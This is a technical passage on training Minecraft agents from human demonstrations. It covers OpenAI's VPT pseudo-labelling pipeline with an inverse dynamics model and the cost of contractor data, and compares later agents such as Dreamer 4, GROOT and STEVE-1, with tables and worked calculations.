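About 88% of the BEDD videos use one variant of the H.264 video format, and most of the rest use another. The amount of data per second also varies, probably because the contractors had different computers. A neural network might detect these differences even though people can't see them. If one contractor's videos had unusual compression and that contractor also built unusual houses, an agent could learn to associate the two. Milani and colleagues point out that the variety might also make agents more robust. They left the videos as they were and did not report a test of either effect.

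Even a demonstration without errors can show something the agent can't do. In *Wall torches*, another thread on AIcrowd's forum, a participant notes that the MineRL players had a sharper picture and could hear the game. They could also put torches on walls, which MineRL agents could not. Filtering can't fully repair this, because deleting the torch placements would leave recordings in which tunnels light up for no visible reason. The alternative is to give agents the same controls as the players, which VPT mostly did by having its agents use a mouse and keyboard.

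## Labelling internet video with a small set of contractor recordings

Internet videos of Minecraft have no action log, whereas some MineRL and VPT recordings are missing only part of theirs. A video may show a player chopping down a tree, but it doesn't include the key presses and mouse movements needed for behavioural cloning. OpenAI inferred these actions with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action at a frame from the frames before and after it.

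### From 1,962 hours to 70,000

The VPT pipeline has four steps:

1. Contractors record 1,962 hours of play, made up of ordinary survival play and some tree chopping.
2. OpenAI trains an inverse dynamics model on these recordings.
3. The model adds a pseudo-label, its guess at the player's action, to every frame of about 70,000 hours of internet video. An image classifier has already removed unsuitable footage.
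4. OpenAI trains a new agent on the pseudo-labelled video by behavioural cloning.

At 72,000 frames an hour, step 3 produces about 5 billion pseudo-labels (calculation).

The cloned agent learned to chop trees and turn logs into planks. It occasionally made a crafting table, averaging 0.19 per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues got it to mine diamonds only after further training with rewards, so *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, overstates what the video taught when it says VPT learned this "from passive observation alone".

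OpenAI contrasts its pipeline with an earlier method in which the agent plays the game to collect training data for the inverse dynamics model. If that agent never uses a furnace, the model has no furnace examples in its training data and will do badly at labelling videos of people using one. Human players reach most parts of the game without help, so OpenAI could train its inverse dynamics model once and leave it unchanged.

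### Inferring an action and predicting one

The inverse dynamics model and the cloned agent have almost the same training objective. As before, $o_t$ is the image at step $t$ and $a_t$ the player's action. For a video of $T$ frames, the inverse dynamics model $p_\phi$ minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

The cloned agent $\pi_\theta$ minimises the usual behavioural cloning loss, with the pseudo-label $\hat{a}_t$ in place of a recorded action:

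$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

The inverse dynamics model gets every frame up to $o_T$, while the agent gets only the frames up to the present, $o_t$, because later frames don't exist yet when it plays.

To predict a player's next mouse movement, a model has to guess what the player wants. A player standing between a cave and a forest might sensibly head for either. If the trees have moved to the right across the screen half a second later, the player must have turned left. Inferring this requires some knowledge of how the game responds to a mouse, but not of the player's plans.

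Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, measured how much the later frames matter. They trained inverse dynamics models on several games, including Minecraft, and varied how much later footage the models received. Average keyboard accuracy across six games rose from 39% with no later frames to 73% with an extra 100 milliseconds, or two Minecraft steps. The correlation between predicted and real horizontal mouse movements rose from 0.11 to 0.80.

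Baker and colleagues estimate that their inverse dynamics model is about 100 times more data-efficient than a cloned agent trained on the same recordings. They attribute this to the game's mechanics being much simpler than the range of things people do in it. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026), Morin, Byeon and colleagues regard earlier explanations of this kind as partial and add a second cause. A perfect inverse dynamics model could often identify with near certainty what a player just did, while even a perfect model of the player could not reliably predict what they will do next. The inverse dynamics model therefore has less randomness in its answers and needs fewer examples to learn them.

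This randomness also complicates the hundredfold figure. If a cloned agent predicts actions less accurately than an inverse dynamics model, it may have learned more slowly, or it may be close to the best accuracy that anyone could reach without seeing the future. Morin and colleagues separate the two by comparing each model with its own ideal. Let $\pi^*$ be the human player, $h^*$ the perfect inverse dynamics model for that player, and $\hat{h}$ the one trained on limited recordings. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They prove that

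$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(h^* \,\|\, \hat{h})$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the agent cloned from the pseudo-labels. The agent's average distance from the human player is therefore no larger than the inverse dynamics model's average distance from perfection. If that model is closer to its ideal than a directly cloned agent is to the human, the pipeline gives a better agent than cloning the recordings does.

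The proof assumes unlimited video, a cloned agent flexible enough to fit it, and recordings and videos that come from the same kind of play. VPT meets the last condition only roughly, because people who make Minecraft videos may play differently from contractors paid by the hour. The footage also differs, because OpenAI's recorder fixed the brightness at Minecraft's default "gloomy" setting and many online videos use a brighter one. Baker and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, colour and framing of the training clips, which probably helped. Morin and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler video games and simulated robot tasks, so the evidence from Minecraft still comes mainly from VPT.

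### The 128-frame window

VPT's inverse dynamics model takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before and the two after. Baker and colleagues found this layer extremely important, probably because a key press often shows up as a small change between neighbouring frames. Later layers can draw on any frame in the window. The model predicts every key separately, along with horizontal and vertical mouse movement, for all 128 frames at once.

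The predictions near the end of the window are less reliable because few later frames are available. At the 128th frame there are none, so the model has to predict what the player is about to do from the earlier frames alone, as a cloned agent would. The first frames have the opposite problem, because the model has few or no earlier frames to use.

Baker and colleagues therefore keep only the middle 64 predictions, then move the window forward by 64 frames and repeat. Each middle section begins where the last one ended, so every frame gets one label. Except at the very start and end of a video, each labelled frame has at least 32 frames (1.6 seconds) of video on either side. Because the windows overlap, the model processes almost every frame twice (calculation).

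### Accuracy of the pseudo-labels

On contractor recordings held back from training, the best inverse dynamics model predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy. It accounted for 97% of the variation in players' mouse movements ($R^2$ of 0.97).

The effect of the remaining 9.4% error rate on key presses depends on where the errors fall, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Breaking a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. If the model missed attack presses at random 9.4% of the time, fewer than 0.3% of 60-frame stretches would be free of errors. An agent that let go of the button that often would need about 200 seconds per log instead of three (calculations). Errors at the start or end of a long press would do much less harm, since the agent would only start or stop a moment early.

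The recordings used to measure the labelling model's accuracy also came from contractors. OpenAI could not measure accuracy on the internet videos it wanted to label, because nobody has the key logs for them. The cloned agent's ability to craft is indirect evidence that many of those labels were good enough.

Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, independently tested OpenAI's released inverse dynamics model. They wanted to check whether world models, which generate video of the game from a list of actions, followed those actions. On real Minecraft footage, the inverse dynamics model had an F1 score of 0.87, which combines the share of its predicted actions that were right with the share of real actions it found. This score is not comparable with 90.6% because Ye and colleagues grouped the actions differently and used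 clips of only 16 frames. They found that accuracy rises with clip length, so the score probably understates what the model can do with its full window.

Ye and colleagues removed frames with open menus and frames in which nothing moved, because they thought the model couldn't process them. Still frames are difficult for any inverse dynamics model, since a key press with no visible effect looks the same as no key press. The menu frames are a bigger concern for VPT, because players craft in menus. VPT's agent did learn to craft from pseudo-labels, so at least some of the menu labels must have been useful, but a team reusing the model should check its labels for menu clicks.

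Ye and colleagues raised one world model's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.81 by using the inverse dynamics model as a source of reward. Rewards from a model trained on 180,000 human preference annotations raised it only to 0.73. Those annotations covered how good a video looked and moved, not whether it matched a list of key presses, so contractor recordings were better suited to the job. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the inverse dynamics model limit their method.

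### Would 100 hours have been enough?

Baker and colleagues also trained inverse dynamics models on smaller sets of contractor recordings. Each model labelled the same internet videos, and the team used behavioural cloning to train a new agent on each set of labels. The table shows the results and the contractors' wages, calculated at $20 an hour.

| Contractor recordings | Wages (calculation) | What the cloned agent did |
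|---|---|---|
| Under 10 hours | Under $200 | No crafting |
| 10 hours | $200 | Some crafting, but no crafting tables |
| 50 hours | $1,000 | Crafting tables appeared |
| 100 hours | $2,000 | Crafting levelled off at about this point |
| 1,962 hours | About $39,000 | Little or no further gain |

Beyond about 100 hours of data, the inverse dynamics model kept improving but the agent's crafting did not, so label quality no longer seemed to be limiting the agent.

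From this result, Baker and colleagues argue in their appendix that they "could likely" get most of their results with $2,000 of contractor recordings. This wording is better than the claim in their conclusion that only about $2,000 of contractor data "was required", because they didn't label the full 70,000 hours with a model trained on only 100 hours of recordings.

The test used about 3,000 hours of video, or 4% of the full set (calculation), made up of the first five minutes of videos that seemed to begin in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, so the test provides little evidence about labels for smelting iron or mining far underground. *Agentic World Modeling* warns that errors in inferred actions build up at the edges of the training data. A random 100 hours of contractor play would probably contain few examples of the late-game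 situations that VPT's most impressive result depended on.

Late-game labels might well have been good enough anyway, because the movements are similar to those earlier in the game. Moving iron into a furnace takes the same mouse movements and clicks as moving planks onto a crafting grid, and turning the head looks similar in a mine and in a forest. The model only has to recognise these movements, not the player's reasons for making them. This makes the $2,000 claim plausible, but it doesn't replace a test on longer videos.

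These were single training runs, like the rest of VPT's. Baker and colleagues attribute the differences beyond 100 hours to noise, but repeated runs might reveal a small gain. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact thresholds because it appears across several dataset sizes. The variety of players may also matter, because 100 hours from two contractors would cost the same as 100 hours from twenty but show fewer ways of playing.

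The $2,000 would not have paid for every VPT result, because it excludes the $8,000 of house-building recordings that OpenAI used to fine-tune the agent. The figure also holds only if the recorder works and no recordings are discarded.

### The price of a labelled hour

Paying contractors to record all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million in wages (calculation). Baker and colleagues say "millions of dollars", which is about right if unused recordings are included. OpenAI spent $36 in total for each hour it used, and at that rate 70,000 hours would have cost about $2.5 million (calculation). One person playing 2,000 hours a year would have needed 35 years to record them.

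| Method | Hours of paid play | Wages | Wages per labelled hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record everything | 70,000 | $1.4 million (calculation) | $20 |
| Pseudo-label, as OpenAI did | 1,962 | About $40,000 | $0.57 (calculation) |
| Pseudo-label with a 100-hour model (not tested on the full set) | 100 | $2,000 | $0.03 (calculation) |

OpenAI's method cut spending on wages by a factor of 35 (calculation). Labelling more video would lower the cost per hour further, because the contractors' recordings are a one-off expense. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could find more than a million hours of video.

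An hour of pseudo-labelled video is worth less than an hour of contractor recording, though, because some of the action labels are wrong and OpenAI had no control over what players did in the videos. For training a general agent, 35 times as many imperfect hours were clearly better value, but the team still paid contractors to record specific tasks, such as building a simple house in ten minutes.

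Computing affects the total cost more than the difference between $2,000 and $40,000 does. Training the inverse dynamics model took 4 days on 32 A100 graphics processors, or 3,072 processor-hours, and training the cloned agent took about 9 days on 720 older V100s, or about 155,500 processor-hours (calculations). Baker and colleagues don't give a price for either. Choi and colleagues price 192 hours on the newer H100 at about $800, or $4.17 an hour. Even at a quarter of that rate, training VPT's agent would cost about $162,000 (calculations), four times the wages for the inverse dynamics model's data.

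Most of this bill would be the same without pseudo-labelling, since cloning an agent from 70,000 recorded hours would take just as long. Pseudo-labelling adds the computing needed to train the inverse dynamics model and run it over the video. A team about to spend that much on cloning would save little by stopping at 100 hours of recordings. Another 400 hours would cost $8,000 (calculation) and could include players and situations that the first 100 missed.

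### Newer inverse dynamics models

Choi and colleagues replaced the single-game model with one trained on 259 hours of recordings from 20 games, including only 10 hours of Minecraft. It predicted 61.0% of keyboard actions in Minecraft correctly, compared with 53.5% for a model trained on Minecraft alone. Recordings of other games can therefore make up for some missing Minecraft data, probably because many games have similar mouse and keyboard controls.

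Both figures are well below VPT's 90.6%, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. Choi and colleagues predict the time of each key press as well as the key, and their recordings come from a newer version of Minecraft. VPT's agents also only began to craft at ten hours of recordings. For Minecraft alone, OpenAI's released model still has stronger evidence. The multi-game model is more useful for a team that wants to label several games and can't pay for a large set of recordings from each.

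Training the labelling model took the 192 processor-hours mentioned above, and Choi and colleagues used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube play from 20 games. They then trained a model for robots. Adding the pseudo-labelled video to its training data raised its success at navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%, but lowered its success on one set of object-handling tasks from 96.6% to 92.2%. The researchers suggest that handling objects depends more on precise human recordings than on the amount and variety of data. If the same holds in Minecraft, pseudo-labels would be better for learning to explore than for learning to place blocks accurately, though the experiment didn't include a Minecraft agent.

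*Pixels to Play* (2025) follows a similar plan for other games. It combines recordings from paid players with public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model, and uses a commercial vision-language model to cut out scenes that aren't gameplay.

All of these inverse dynamics models learn only from recordings with known actions. Morin and colleagues also studied a way to use the unlabelled video at this stage. One model learns to summarise the change between two frames as a short code, and a second learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Neither needs a record of which keys the player pressed. The system then learns which code corresponds to which action from a small set of labelled recordings. In Minecraft, contractors might only have to record enough play to match codes to actions, because the system would learn how frames change from the unlabelled video.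 Morin and colleagues improved an existing version of the method by converting the codes to actions first and then training an agent to imitate the labelled video, but they tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 much simpler games.

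## How performance grows with hours of demonstrations

Pseudo-labelling let OpenAI obtain far more hours of demonstrations than it could have paid contractors to record. To test whether the extra hours helped, Baker and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a series of agents on between 1 and about 70,000 hours of play.

### From 1 hour to 70,000

They tested each agent as it was, then fine-tuned it on about 420 hours of contractors building houses and tested it again.

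| Training data | Action labels | Size of network | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 hours | Recorded from contractors | 71 million weights | No crafting tables | No stone tools |
| 5,000 hours up to part of the full set | Pseudo-labels | 71 million weights | Crafting tables begin above 5,000 hours | No stone tools |
| About 70,000 hours | Pseudo-labels | 500 million weights | Crafting tables | Stone tools appear |

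Log collecting and mining also improved with more data. With all 70,000 hours, the fine-tuned agents made crafting tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often.

Between 1,000 and 5,000 hours, the data also changes from contractors' recordings to pseudo-labelled video. This probably put the larger sets at a disadvantage, because pseudo-labels contain errors and the contractors' recordings came from the same game engine as the test. The agents improved anyway, which suggests that the extra hours, or the variety that came with them, helped. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on 1,000 hours of pseudo-labelled video, which would have shown how much the change of source mattered.

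The last agent is also about seven times the size of the others, because OpenAI couldn't afford to train the big network at every point. In a separate comparison in the same paper, Baker and colleagues trained both sizes on the full internet set. The small agent played better without fine-tuning and made a few wooden tools, but the big agent played better after fine-tuning on house building. The curve therefore probably understates how much the extra video helped agents without fine-tuning and overstates how much it helped fine-tuned ones. The bigger network may also partly explain the stone tools.

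Agents can learn to make crafting tables from fewer than 5,000 hours of video. In OpenAI's test of smaller labelling models, about 3,000 hours of early-game video was enough. Players usually need a crafting table at that stage, so each hour contained more relevant examples than an hour of general play.

### When the loss rose but play did not suffer

The main VPT agent made 30 training passes over its 70,000 hours of video. After the seventh pass, its loss began to rise on the contractor recordings, which it had never trained on, but kept falling on internet video held back from training.

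Continuing to train the agent after its loss on unseen data began to rise, which is normally a sign to stop, did not make its play noticeably worse. Without fine-tuning, performance levelled off a third of the way through training, but the agent continued to improve in ways that showed only after fine-tuning. When Baker and colleagues took snapshots of the agent throughout training and fine-tuned each one on house building, later snapshots generally crafted more.

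They tentatively suggest that the agent became too specialized to the look of internet video, which differs from that of the contractors' game. A few steps of fine-tuning on house building corrected this. Loss on the other contractor recordings fell quickly for networks of every size, and the largest network went from the highest loss to the lowest. Stopping training when the contractor loss rose, or when play without fine-tuning stopped improving, would have produced a worse agent to fine-tune.

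### Commissioned houses and selected video

OpenAI also fine-tuned VPT on the 3,000 hours of early-game video, so a small commissioned dataset can be compared with a larger one selected by keyword. The multipliers in the table are relative to VPT before fine-tuning.

| | House building | Early-game video |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 420 | About 3,000 |
| Action labels | Recorded | Pseudo-labels |
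| Extra contractor wages | About $8,000 | None |
| Computing for fine-tuning | 96 processor-hours (calculation) | 768 processor-hours (calculation) |
| Crafting tables | 213 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| Planks | 59 times | 6.1 times |
| Logs | 7 times | 4.3 times |
| New skills | Wooden tools, mining stone, stone tools | None |

One reason for the difference is that the early-game video was already in VPT's training data, so fine-tuning on it gave that video more weight but added nothing new. The house-building recordings were new, had real action labels and came from the game engine used in the test.

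The house-building demonstrations also contained a lot of toolmaking. OpenAI had asked for houses, but many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe, mining stone and crafting stone tools. If sessions lasted 10 to 20 minutes, the 420 hours contain about 1,260 to 2,520 sessions, and these opening minutes add up to at most 84 hours (calculations).

The 213-fold increase is hard to turn into an absolute number. VPT made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, and 213 times that is about 40, or seven times the contractors' own rate (calculations). An agent could make that many by repeating the opening of a house-building session. The starting rate may also have been lower than 0.19. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* tested a pretrained VPT agent, which made a crafting table in only 1.7% of hour-long games. To average 0.19 per hour, it would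 have had to make about 11 in each game where it made any (calculation). The new skills are stronger evidence that the house-building data helped than the 213-fold increase is.

### The better start for reinforcement learning

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a version of VPT with 248 million weights to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of play, rewarding it for each item along the way. Starting from VPT without fine-tuning, the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron. Starting from the version fine-tuned on early-game video, it learned the whole sequence. The table compares its success rates with those of people who had the same goal.

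| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent needed 194,000 or 233,000 hours of practice in the game, depending on which of the paper's two frame totals is correct (calculations). The same training taught an agent with random starting weights almost nothing, so the demonstrations made the practice effective.

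They could do so only because OpenAI stopped the agent from forgetting them. While an agent is learning to chop trees for a reward, it can lose skills that it will need later, such as using a crafting table. To prevent this, the training added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained agent $\pi_{pt}$:

$$L = \rho \, D_{KL}(\pi_{pt} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The penalty's weight, $\rho$, started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended at about 0.027 (calculation). The agent therefore stayed close to human habits early on and was freer to depart from them later. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before reinforcement learning.

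OpenAI compared the house-building agent and the early-game agent as starting points in a preliminary experiment. The house-building agent, which was good at crafting, was ahead at first. The early-game agent overtook it after about 800,000 games, or 133,000 hours of play (calculation). The early-game agent's final reward was only slightly higher, but it showed signs of smelting iron, so OpenAI used it for the main runs.

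The house-building instructions may explain this. They limited contractors to wooden or stone tools, so contractors had little reason to smelt iron. Fine-tuning on those recordings could have weakened what VPT had learned about furnaces from internet video, and the penalty would then have kept the agent close to the weakened version. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation. They ran each version once, with different rewards and a stronger penalty than in the main experiment, so the ranking is uncertain. A team that could run only half as much practice might well do better with the house-building recordings.

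### A few dozen demonstrations

The 2021 BASALT entrants had 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. Obsidian, the team that came second, used no other human data. Shah and colleagues describe its method, Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), which extracts more from each demonstration than behavioural cloning does.

IQ-Learn trains a network to give a score $Q(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The score takes into account what is likely to follow. The same scores define both how the agent acts and what reward the demonstrators seem to have been pursuing:

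$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later events. Training adjusts the scores to make the implied reward of the demonstrators' behaviour high compared with that of the agent's own.

An agent trained by behavioural cloning learns what people did in the situations they encountered, and with 40 demonstrations it will soon reach a situation that nobody recorded. IQ-Learn scores an action partly by where it leads, so the agent can learn to return to familiar situations. Obsidian's agents also practised in the game during training, which gave them experience of their own mistakes. This practice required no human time, but it gave the agents data beyond the demonstrations.

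Obsidian also gave its agents a form of memory. On the waterfall task, this helped them stay nearby and end the episode after pouring the water, which often determined whether they succeeded. The team removed null actions from the demonstrations and let an agent end an episode only when it was confident enough. Obsidian had the best score for finding caves and finished well above the organisers' cloning baseline, which had access to the same demonstrations.

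UniTeam's 2022 agent searched the demonstrations for a matching moment, so it did not need a new network trained to imitate them. VPT's network turned each recorded moment into a list of numbers, and the agent looked for the list closest to the one for its current situation. When the game no longer resembled the recording, it searched again. A new demonstration only had to be stored, and it became useful as soon as the agent met a similar situation. But the search depended on VPT's network, which had learned from 70,000 hours of video, so UniTeam does not show that a small dataset is enough on its own.

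The 2022 entrants had far more demonstrations than those in 2021, but comparing the two competitions doesn't show how much the extra demonstrations helped, because too much else changed. The 2022 agents used a mouse and keyboard and could build on VPT, while the 2021 agents had simplified controls and no such starting point. The teams and methods were also different. Judges only compared agents within the same competition, so the scores have no common scale. Shah and colleagues warn that this makes scores from different years hard to compare, and that repeating the 2021 judging might have reordered the top three.

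To measure how performance grows with more data, someone would have to train one method on, for example, 10, 50 and 361 hours of the 2022 demonstrations and have the same judges compare the resulting agents.

### Getting more from the same recordings

Researchers have since used the contractor recordings that OpenAI published to train much better agents. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent from Google DeepMind. The researchers took 2,541 hours of the recordings, held back 10% for testing, and trained Dreamer 4 on the rest without letting it play the real game.

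Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, which predicts how the picture will change in response to each action. It then learns to imitate the contractors and to predict rewards, which the researchers took from the recordings' logs of items mined, crafted and used. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside the world model, where a mistake wastes only computing time.

The researchers compared it with several simpler agents in 1,000 hour-long games each. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item. All of them except VPT learned Minecraft from the same contractor recordings.

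| Agent | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on early-game video | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 63.8 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning, told which item to get next | 93.5 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, a vision-language model, told which item to get next | 97.2 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
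| Cloning from the world model, told which item to get next | 99.1 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The second row conflicts with one of VPT's main conclusions, that contractor recordings are far more valuable for training a labelling model than for cloning directly. In VPT's curve, an agent cloned from 1,000 hours of contractor recordings made no crafting tables. The agent in the second row, cloned from at most 2,300 hours, made one in 64% of games.

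The extra hours can't explain much of that. The newer agent trained only on stretches in which a player completed one of 20 relevant tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. It also predicted several actions ahead and used a more modern network. The published recordings include sessions with specific assignments, whereas the contractor hours in VPT's curve were ordinary play and tree chopping. As with the house-building data, having a higher proportion of relevant examples probably made a large difference.

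The comparison is also a little unfair to VPT, because the researchers chose the version fine-tuned on early-game video and left out the house-building version, which could make stone tools. Their result shows that direct cloning can work much better than OpenAI's experiment suggested, but the 70,000 hours of video may still be useful, since nobody has combined them with the newer method.

Dreamer 4 still rarely found diamonds. It succeeded in 7 of 1,000 games, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4% (calculation). It also had help with planning during the test, when it followed a fixed list of goals written by the researchers, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks. After reinforcement learning, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games, but this took a vast amount of practice in the real game.

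The Dreamer 4 paper says that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but this comparison includes video that OpenAI filtered out before training VPT. Compared with the 70,000 hours that VPT actually trained on, the ratio is about 28 (calculation). Dreamer 4 used more hours of paid demonstrations than VPT, 2,541 compared with the 1,962 used to produce VPT's pseudo-labels. At $20 an hour, the 2,541 hours cost about $51,000 in wages (calculation), which OpenAI had already paid.

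### How many of the hours need action labels?

The Dreamer 4 paper also trained world models on all the video but with most of the actions hidden. It tested how accurately each model predicted the next 16 frames when given the player's real actions, using two standard measures of image similarity: PSNR, which compares pixels, and SSIM, which compares visual structure. It reported the results on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of a model trained with no action labels and 100% is the accuracy of one trained with all of them.

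| Hours with action labels | Wages for those hours (calculation) | Pixel accuracy | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | About $51,000 | 100% | 100% |

The labelled hours came from the start of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have. A team that spread its labels more widely might do even better.

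In a second test, the model trained on action labels only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans, along with unlabelled video of the Nether and the End, two other dimensions with very different scenery. It reached 76% and 80% on the two measures in those dimensions. Turning left changes the picture in much the same way whether the player is looking at trees or lava, so labels from one place can be used for another.

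OpenAI's labelling model also seemed to need only about 100 hours, but the two results are less comparable than they look. OpenAI measured how well an agent crafted, while *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* measured how well a model predicted video. The researchers did not train a diamond-hunting agent on 100 labelled hours. All the unlabelled video came from OpenAI's own recorder, with its clean picture and fixed settings, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on internet video.

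### GROOT, STEVE-1 and the hours behind later agents

Other teams used OpenAI's recordings to build agents that follow instructions. For *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that takes its instructions from a short video. One part of the network converts a 128-frame clip into a list of numbers that represents its goal, and another part predicts the player's actions given that goal. The recordings serve as their own instructions during training, so nobody has to describe them in words.

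GROOT's main baseline was the agent from *STEVE-1* (2023), which accepts either text or a 16-frame clip. A second model, trained on clips paired with text, translates written instructions into visual ones. According to Cai and colleagues, STEVE-1's developers fine-tuned the early-game version of VPT on contractor recordings. STEVE-1 therefore benefited from VPT's 70,000 hours, while GROOT learned to play from contractor recordings alone. Human judges still rated GROOT 150 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons.

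STEVE-1 remained better at crafting tasks. GROOT did particularly well at building, where a clip can show the steps as well as the result. In a diamond test, both agents received one clip of digging down and another of mining sideways. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16%) and STEVE-1 in none. The clips don't include toolmaking, so the agents probably started with a pickaxe, and the 16% isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%.

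Cai and colleagues describe GROOT's dataset as 1.6 billion frames lasting about 2,000 hours, but that frame count is much too high. At 20 frames a second, 2,000 hours contain only 144 million frames, and 1.6 billion frames would take about 22,000 hours (calculations). The 2,000 hours must be closer to the truth, because OpenAI would have had to pay about $444,000 for 22,000 hours (calculation), nearly three times its entire spending on contractors. The frame count may have a misplaced decimal point, since 160 million frames would come to about 2,200 hours (calculation).

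An agent can also find diamonds without demonstrations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, an earlier agent in the Dreamer series that learned entirely from its own play. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play (calculation). OpenAI's agent without demonstrations had failed to collect logs reliably after more than 100 times as much play.

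But DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. It received a list of its inventory and could craft an item with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. The learning algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. DreamerV3 also needed a programmed reward, which rules out this approach for the BASALT tasks.

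| Agent | Recorded demonstrations | Other training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on house building | 1,962 hours for the labelling model, about 420 for fine-tuning | About 70,000 hours of pseudo-labelled video | Stone tools |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 1,962 hours for the labelling model | About 70,000 hours of pseudo-labelled video, at least 194,000 hours of its own play | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute games |
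| STEVE-1 | Contractor recordings for fine-tuning | VPT's pseudo-labelled video, clips paired with text | Follows short instructions, no diamonds in 25 attempts |
| GROOT | About 2,000 hours | None | Follows video instructions, diamonds in 16% of 25 attempts |
| DreamerV3 | None | About 1,400 hours of its own play | Diamonds, with simplified crafting |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours, including those held back for testing | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |

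## Labels on single frames

Frame labels can't teach an agent which keys to press, but OpenAI used them to choose which internet videos its agent should learn from. The teams that won the BASALT competitions in 2021 and 2022 used them to help their agents recognise caves, animals and building sites.

### Cleaning 270,000 hours of video

OpenAI found its videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners", then dropped any whose title or description contained words like "xbox", "timelapse" or "multiplayer". That left about 270,000 hours, but some videos had a logo or the narrator's face over the game. Others had nothing to do with Minecraft or showed creative mode, in which players don't have to gather materials.

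Baker and colleagues used a trial task to choose five Mechanical Turk workers, then asked them to sort screenshots. They told the workers to look at the bottom of the screen, where survival mode shows rows of hearts and drumsticks for health and hunger, while creative mode shows only the items the player is carrying. The final set had 8,800 images: 2,200 of clean survival play, 2,200 of survival play with an overlay, and 4,400 of anything else.

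The classifier had two parts. CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions, turned each screenshot into a list of 1,024 numbers. A support vector machine then learned to separate the three categories. To decide between two categories, it compares a new image $x$ with the labelled images $x_i$:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

The exponential is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. Training determines the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$, and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the category.

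OpenAI applied the classifier to the videos in four steps:

1. Classify three frames from every second of video.
2. Keep a video only if at least 80% of those frames are clean.
3. Smooth the results by replacing each one with the majority verdict of the seven frames centred on it, which cover about 2.3 seconds (calculation).
4. Keep every unbroken clean segment that lasts at least five seconds.

About 70,000 hours remained. The 80% rule threw out some good footage, because an hour-long video with 45 clean minutes is only 75% clean, so the rule would have discarded all of it. The smoothing step prevents one misclassified frame from cutting a good segment in two, but it also lets brief overlays through. A "subscribe" button that appears for a second affects about three frames, and the smoothing treats them as clean because most of the frames around them are clean.

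Baker and colleagues describe the filter without giving its accuracy. They expected that an agent trained on unfiltered video would probably still play well, given enough data, a big enough network and enough computing, so the filter was mainly meant to save computing. Thirty training passes over all 270,000 hours of video would have taken about 600,000 processor-hours, compared with the 155,500 that OpenAI used (calculations).

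### Why each image cost 3.6 cents

OpenAI spent $319.96 on the labelling, or 3.6 cents for each of the 8,800 images in the final set. Each label cost two cents, one for the worker and one for Amazon's fees. The fees came to $159.98, half the total.

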